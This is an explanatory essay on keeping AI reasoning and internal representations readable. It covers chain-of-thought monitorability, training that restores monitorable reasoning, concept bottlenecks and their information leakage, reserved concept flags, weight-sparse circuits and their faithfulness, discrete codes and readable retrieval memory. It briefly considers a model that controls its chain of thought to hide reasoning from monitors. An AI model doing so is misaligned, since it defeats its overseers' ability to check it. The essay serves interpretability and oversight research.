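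draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the perplexity of a base model is strongly correlated with what its fine-tuned versions can do without a chain of thought. The essay calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their models. A correlation across models can't isolate perplexity as the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer. But if the link is causal, developers can't avoid the problem just by rejecting looped architectures, since they would have to give up some of the progress in pretraining too.

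OpenAI calls its two proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can control its text may never use that ability to hide anything. Neither proxy measures how often a monitor catches actual misbehaviour, which matters most in practice. The researchers still conclude from the two proxies that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

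Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much the text reduces uncertainty about that output. For example, if a reader gives the model's answer a probability of 25% after seeing only the question and 50% after also seeing the reasoning, the reasoning has supplied one bit of information. The reward needs no human labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

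Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tested this on three models whose earlier training had deliberately made their reasoning less monitorable, in one case by compressing it. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded this way, the extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, a chain of thought can be highly informative about the output without explaining its cause. If it only announced the answer, for example, it would not reveal how or why the model had chosen it.

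## Which structural constraints keep representations readable, and what do they cost?

The need to write out long calculations is a structural constraint that makes some of a model's intermediate steps readable. Developers can add other constraints before or during training, such as routing a model's information through named concepts, forcing most of its weights to be zero, or requiring its intermediate states to be codes, pictures or short statements of fact. These constraints may reduce accuracy or require more computing power. They can also fail unnoticed if information bypasses the part of the model that people read.

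### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from its input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. As an example, suppose a passport office wants to reject photographs in which the person is smiling or has closed eyes. The first stage gives each concept a score from 0 to 1, and the second computes the probability of rejection as

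p = σ(4 · smiling + 4 · eyes closed − 2),

where σ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe. A photograph that scores 0.9 for smiling and 0.1 for closed eyes has an 88% probability of rejection. If a clerk sees that the person is only grimacing and changes the first score to 0, the probability falls to 17%.

Unlike a direction found with a probe, these scores must determine the answer, because the second stage has no other input. But they may also contain information that their names don't describe.

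Suppose clerks used to reject older people's photographs more often, and the model learns from their decisions. If both stages train together, the first may learn to score smiling older people at 0.9 and smiling younger people at 0.7. When their eyes are open, the older people then have an 83% probability of rejection and the younger people 69%. Age has leaked into the smile score, although both scores correctly indicate a smile. A reader would probably conclude that the model was less sure about the younger people's smiles.

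Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 closes this leak but also discards the difference between a faint smile and a broad grin. Leakage is still possible, because the first stage could label some unsmiling older people as smiling. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites several studies of leakage, including one on "hard" bottlenecks, which use yes-or-no concepts.

Training favors leakage most when the list of concepts omits something the answer depends on, because a model that passes only the named concepts to the second stage will then be less accurate than one that leaks. Some designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed inputs to the second stage. This can recover accuracy, but the named concepts no longer fully determine the answer.

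Labelling the concepts is expensive too. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that the expert labour required has limited the use of these models. One alternative is to have a language model propose the concepts and use CLIP to score them. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) writes such a model as

h(x) = f(g(V(x), E)),

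where V(x) is CLIP's vector for the image, each row of E is its vector for one concept's name, g measures how similar the image is to each concept, and f turns these similarities into class probabilities. Nobody has to label any images with concepts, but the similarities are soft scores, so they can leak. Language models can also supply concept labels for training, though some will be wrong. Li and Huai estimate how uncertain each label is and take this into account during training.

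### Named concepts in a language model

This idea is harder to apply to a language model, because no short list of concepts contains everything the model needs to choose its next word. *From Found to Designed* (2026) maps the places where developers can build concepts into language models, but does not say which is best, because that depends on the available computing power and how much the architecture can acceptably change. Representations called "concepts" are also not always readable by a person. In "large concept models", for instance, a concept is the vector for a whole sentence, and its coordinates have no assigned meaning.

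In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) argue that a 2025 version of concept bottlenecks for language models limits what a model can do by forcing all computation through named concepts. They tried a looser constraint on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini. They reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in its residual stream as flags for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming) and left the rest unconstrained.

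Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, so the model could learn to use them. In the second, they stopped supplying the values and penalised the model for setting the flags incorrectly. The training data was 50,000 artificial texts, each labelled by whether writing it required knowledge of each concept, even if the text never named the concept.

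After training, the researchers could change what the model wrote by overwriting the flags. When asked for a funny story, it wrote about a dog if "animals" and "dogs" were both on, and about an owl and a squirrel if "animals" was on and "dogs" was off. With "programming" switched on as well as "animals" and "dogs", it wrote about a dog learning to code.

To look for other copies of the same information, Ye and Cui trained linear probes on one layer. Before the flags were installed, probes on all 3,072 dimensions detected the five concepts with 82.3% average accuracy. Afterwards, probes that could not read the flags averaged 71.9%. Accuracy for finance, which had no flag, fell by only 1.6 points. Ye and Cui conclude that the model gradually removes duplicate information because keeping it is inefficient. The model may also rely on the flags because the first training stage supplied correct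 labels for the text the model was learning to predict.

A lot of information remained outside the flags. For example, probes could still detect programming with 93.2% accuracy. The model may therefore still represent programming when its programming flag is off, so the flags work better as controls than as a complete record of what the model is using.

The loss in performance was small for a few flags but grew with their number. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, perplexity rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 with 128. At about three dimensions per concept, as in the main experiment, 128 dimensions would cover only about 40 concepts.

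### Training with mostly zero weights

Sparse-weight training limits how many connections each part of a model can have, in the hope that people can follow the ones that remain. It doesn't give the model named concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse-weight models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. This method requires training a new model, whereas weight decomposition starts from an ordinary model that has already been trained.

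The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of activations at many points in the network. With so few connections, a neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many of them.

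To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They fixed every neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average activation (mean ablation). They then counted the circuit's connections.

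Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the sparse model severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient under this test.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type to the end of the string.

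Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and the model treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which suggests that the circuit could fail on long lists. As predicted, the full model often failed to close long nested lists correctly. The same failure occurred in dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment could also make the full model treat a flat list as nested.

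Some circuits were less clear. The parts of the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues identified had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and on harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined by hand.

Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both, because the nonzero weights could be placed among more possible connections. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

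Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond through "bridges", simple maps between them at each layer. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. This sharply increased the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark after a double one. A second edit, meant to make the model write a colon instead of starting a new line, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and they call these results preliminary.

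### Does a small circuit describe the model?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced.

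Drori then tested the search procedure on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence opening that mentioned a man and "when" after one that mentioned a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes, but the nonsense circuit still shows that the search can produce behaviour the full model does not have.

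In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". In every example used for the search, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they must have been using the shortcut.

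Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori's choice to replace removed activations with zero instead of their average may also contribute to the problem, since it gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. A reply to the post recommends removing random or deliberately harmful combinations of parts, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose weights. The 16-fold difference is therefore good evidence that sparse models can do these tasks with fewer connections, but weaker evidence that the models normally use the circuits found.

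### Explaining one weight at a time

Testing weights one at a time avoids the search for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change. A language model then reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". Each rule is a short Python function.

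To score a rule, the researchers keep the weight at zero except where the rule applies, then do the reverse. If ΔL is the increase in loss from removing the weight everywhere, and L₀ is the original loss, they calculate

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/ΔL,
inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L₀)/ΔL.

L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, and L_elsewhere is the loss with it restored everywhere else. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it elsewhere leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the required 0.75. Rules that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count, because a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

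The researchers tested Gao and colleagues' model, Drori's sparse and dense models, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The last column below counts only weights whose rule worked reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
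| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and training data. The dense model's weights usually had smaller individual effects, which are harder to measure, so part of the gap between the models may come from the test. About a quarter of the sparse model's weights with large effects had a reliable rule.

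In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero input weights, each with its own rule, such as one for two-digit numbers. But a rule only predicts when a weight matters and does not explain what the weight computes. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable explanation.

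### Discrete codes

A codebook limits what each vector can carry. It is a list of K vectors, and a program replaces any activation z with the number of the closest entry:

s = the k that minimises ‖z − e_k‖.

A code from a codebook with K entries can carry at most log₂K bits, or 3 bits if there are eight entries. This keeps it from carrying extra information the way a soft concept score can in its decimals. However, the codes start out with no meaning, and a sequence of them can represent things that no single code does.

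Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, applied an eight-entry codebook to V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting hidden vectors for missing parts of a video and doesn't produce images that could be inspected. Liu left the model unchanged and trained only the codebook and a small layer in front of it, so the codes are a readout, like a probe. They would constrain the model only if later stages received nothing else, but V-JEPA 2's full vectors remained available.

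Liu compared the codes for pairs of actions. Archery and bowling stood for different grips, kite flying and high jumping for different object shapes, and marching and archery for different patterns of movement. The same code was the most common in all five categories. Nearly all archery videos and about 90% of bowling videos had this code. Marching differed most, at about 70%. Knowing the code gave 0.117 bits of information about whether a video showed marching or archery, and 0.036 bits for each of the other pairs.

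Liu reports that all three differences are statistically significant, with probabilities of about one in 10,000 or less. But as Liu acknowledges, these calculations treat the 1,568 vectors from each video as independent observations, although they all show the same scene, and there were only nine or ten videos per category. With ten in each, archery and bowling differ by a single video. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, shows that a difference as large as ten out of ten versus seven out of ten would arise by chance about one time in five.

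More videos would solve this problem but would not show what the codes represent. Bowling takes place indoors and archery often outdoors, so even a reliable difference between their codes could reflect the background rather than the grip. A statistical test can show that codes vary with the type of video, but a researcher would have to change one property at a time to find out what a code represents, and change the code itself to find out whether a model uses it.

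### Intermediate states as pictures

Another way to make each step visible is to keep it in the form of a picture. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network with about 20 million parameters to turn a picture of a maze into the same picture with the solution drawn in red. The training data was a million pairs of mazes and solutions. If x₀ is the unsolved maze and x₁ the solved one, the training pictures are blends of the two,

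x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁,

and the network learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. To solve a new maze, a program adds a tenth of the predicted difference, gives the resulting picture back to the network, and repeats this ten times. Between steps, the network receives nothing except the picture and the value of t, so no separate hidden state can carry information forward.

Medeiros used 50 smaller steps to measure when the solution appeared in 20 mazes. The test detected none of the path up to t = 0.68, 24.8% of it at 0.70 and 99.6% at 0.72. The timing was the same in every maze, and all parts of the path appeared together. Medeiros compares this to a sudden insight after a long period of unseen work.

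The blending formula suggests a simpler explanation. A pixel on the path changes from white to red, so its green and blue values both fall as 1 − t. If the test counts a pixel as red once these values drop below 0.3, it will find no red pixels before t = 0.7 and almost the whole path just after. Medeiros also saw faint pink along the whole path in the early steps, as this explanation predicts.

The network has to compute the path before the picture changes, because at t = 0 its input is only the unsolved maze, and the difference it must predict is zero except on the path. Five steps gave almost as good a solution as 100 (an overlap with the correct path of 0.969 against 0.973), which also suggests that the later pictures contribute little. The pictures are readable, but the network probably does most of the solving in its hidden activations during the first step. Decoding the first prediction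 directly would test this, as would erasing part of a half-finished path and seeing whether the network restores it.

### Hidden storage with readable retrieval

A memory system can store information in hidden vectors and make only what it retrieves readable. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval*, built one called LatentGraphMem for questions about long documents. A small language model reads the document in pieces and extracts up to 150 facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a documentary, "released in" and a year. The system turns each fact into a vector uᵢ and the question into a vector v, then scores the fact as

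sᵢ = vᵀWuᵢ,

where W is a learned matrix. It writes the 30 highest-scoring facts as text, and a second language model answers from the question and those facts alone.

A reader can therefore see everything the second model received from the document. In one example, the question was which of two documentaries came out first, and the system retrieved both dates. A competing memory system found only one, and another, which kept its memory in hidden vectors, showed no evidence for its answer.

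For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 54.74% when it read the full text to 63.34% with LatentGraphMem. The results varied by test:

| Test | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, retrieved facts | Word overlap, full text | Word overlap, retrieved facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 72.6% | 90.2% | 62.5 | 71.2 |
| WikiHop (facts from several documents) | 40.6% | 48.8% | 31.6 | 40.4 |
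| NarrativeQA (stories) | 51.0% | 51.0% | 63.8 | 37.6 |

The last two columns measure how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer. The constraint helped when a question depended on a few separate facts, but for stories, accuracy stayed the same and the wording matched the reference much less closely. A list of facts may omit much of what makes a story coherent. The HotpotQA gains also need some caution because a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 80.2% from the full text, higher than the larger model. Differences in how models phrase their answers may affect the scores.

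The readable facts do not show why the system chose them or what it left out, since both depend on the hidden vectors. Training also rewards only correct final answers, so it does not directly check whether an extracted fact matches the document.

### Would developers accept the cost?

Even if a constraint keeps representations readable, a company that adopts it may get a weaker model than a competitor that spends the same money without it. If a dense model cost $10 million to train, a model with sparse weights and similar ability would cost $1 billion to $10 billion by Gao and colleagues' estimate, and it would also cost more to run. Leo Gao, the first author, calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and considers the need to train a new model a downside of the method.

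Better engineering could reduce the penalty, since many neurons in the current sparse models do nothing and the software does not fully exploit the zeros. But graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. The widely used H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second this way, compared with about 60 trillion on the circuits that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues argue that even hardware built for sparse models could not match hardware built for dense ones, because it would need extra space for the wiring that connects each weight to the right place. They do not expect sparse models of this kind to match the best dense models.

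The penalty appears to vary by constraint. Sixteen flags raised perplexity by about 1%, and LatentGraphMem improved average accuracy. These constraints carry little penalty partly because they apply to a small part of the system. The flags left most of Phi-3-Mini's residual stream unconstrained, and LatentGraphMem uses ordinary transformers whose internal workings are as hard to read as before. Sparse training constrains nearly every weight, which can make individual connections readable but also makes the penalty so large.

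Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a sparse model on only a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception. Bridges would link it to a leading dense model, which developers could keep for ordinary use. Whether this would work depends on the bridges, which have so far been tested only on small models.

Representations may also be partly readable without any structural constraint. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits using those neurons. If this holds for the largest models, developers would have less reason to train models with sparse weights. But nothing built into an ordinary model limits where else it can carry the same information, so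 researchers would still have to test each circuit they found.
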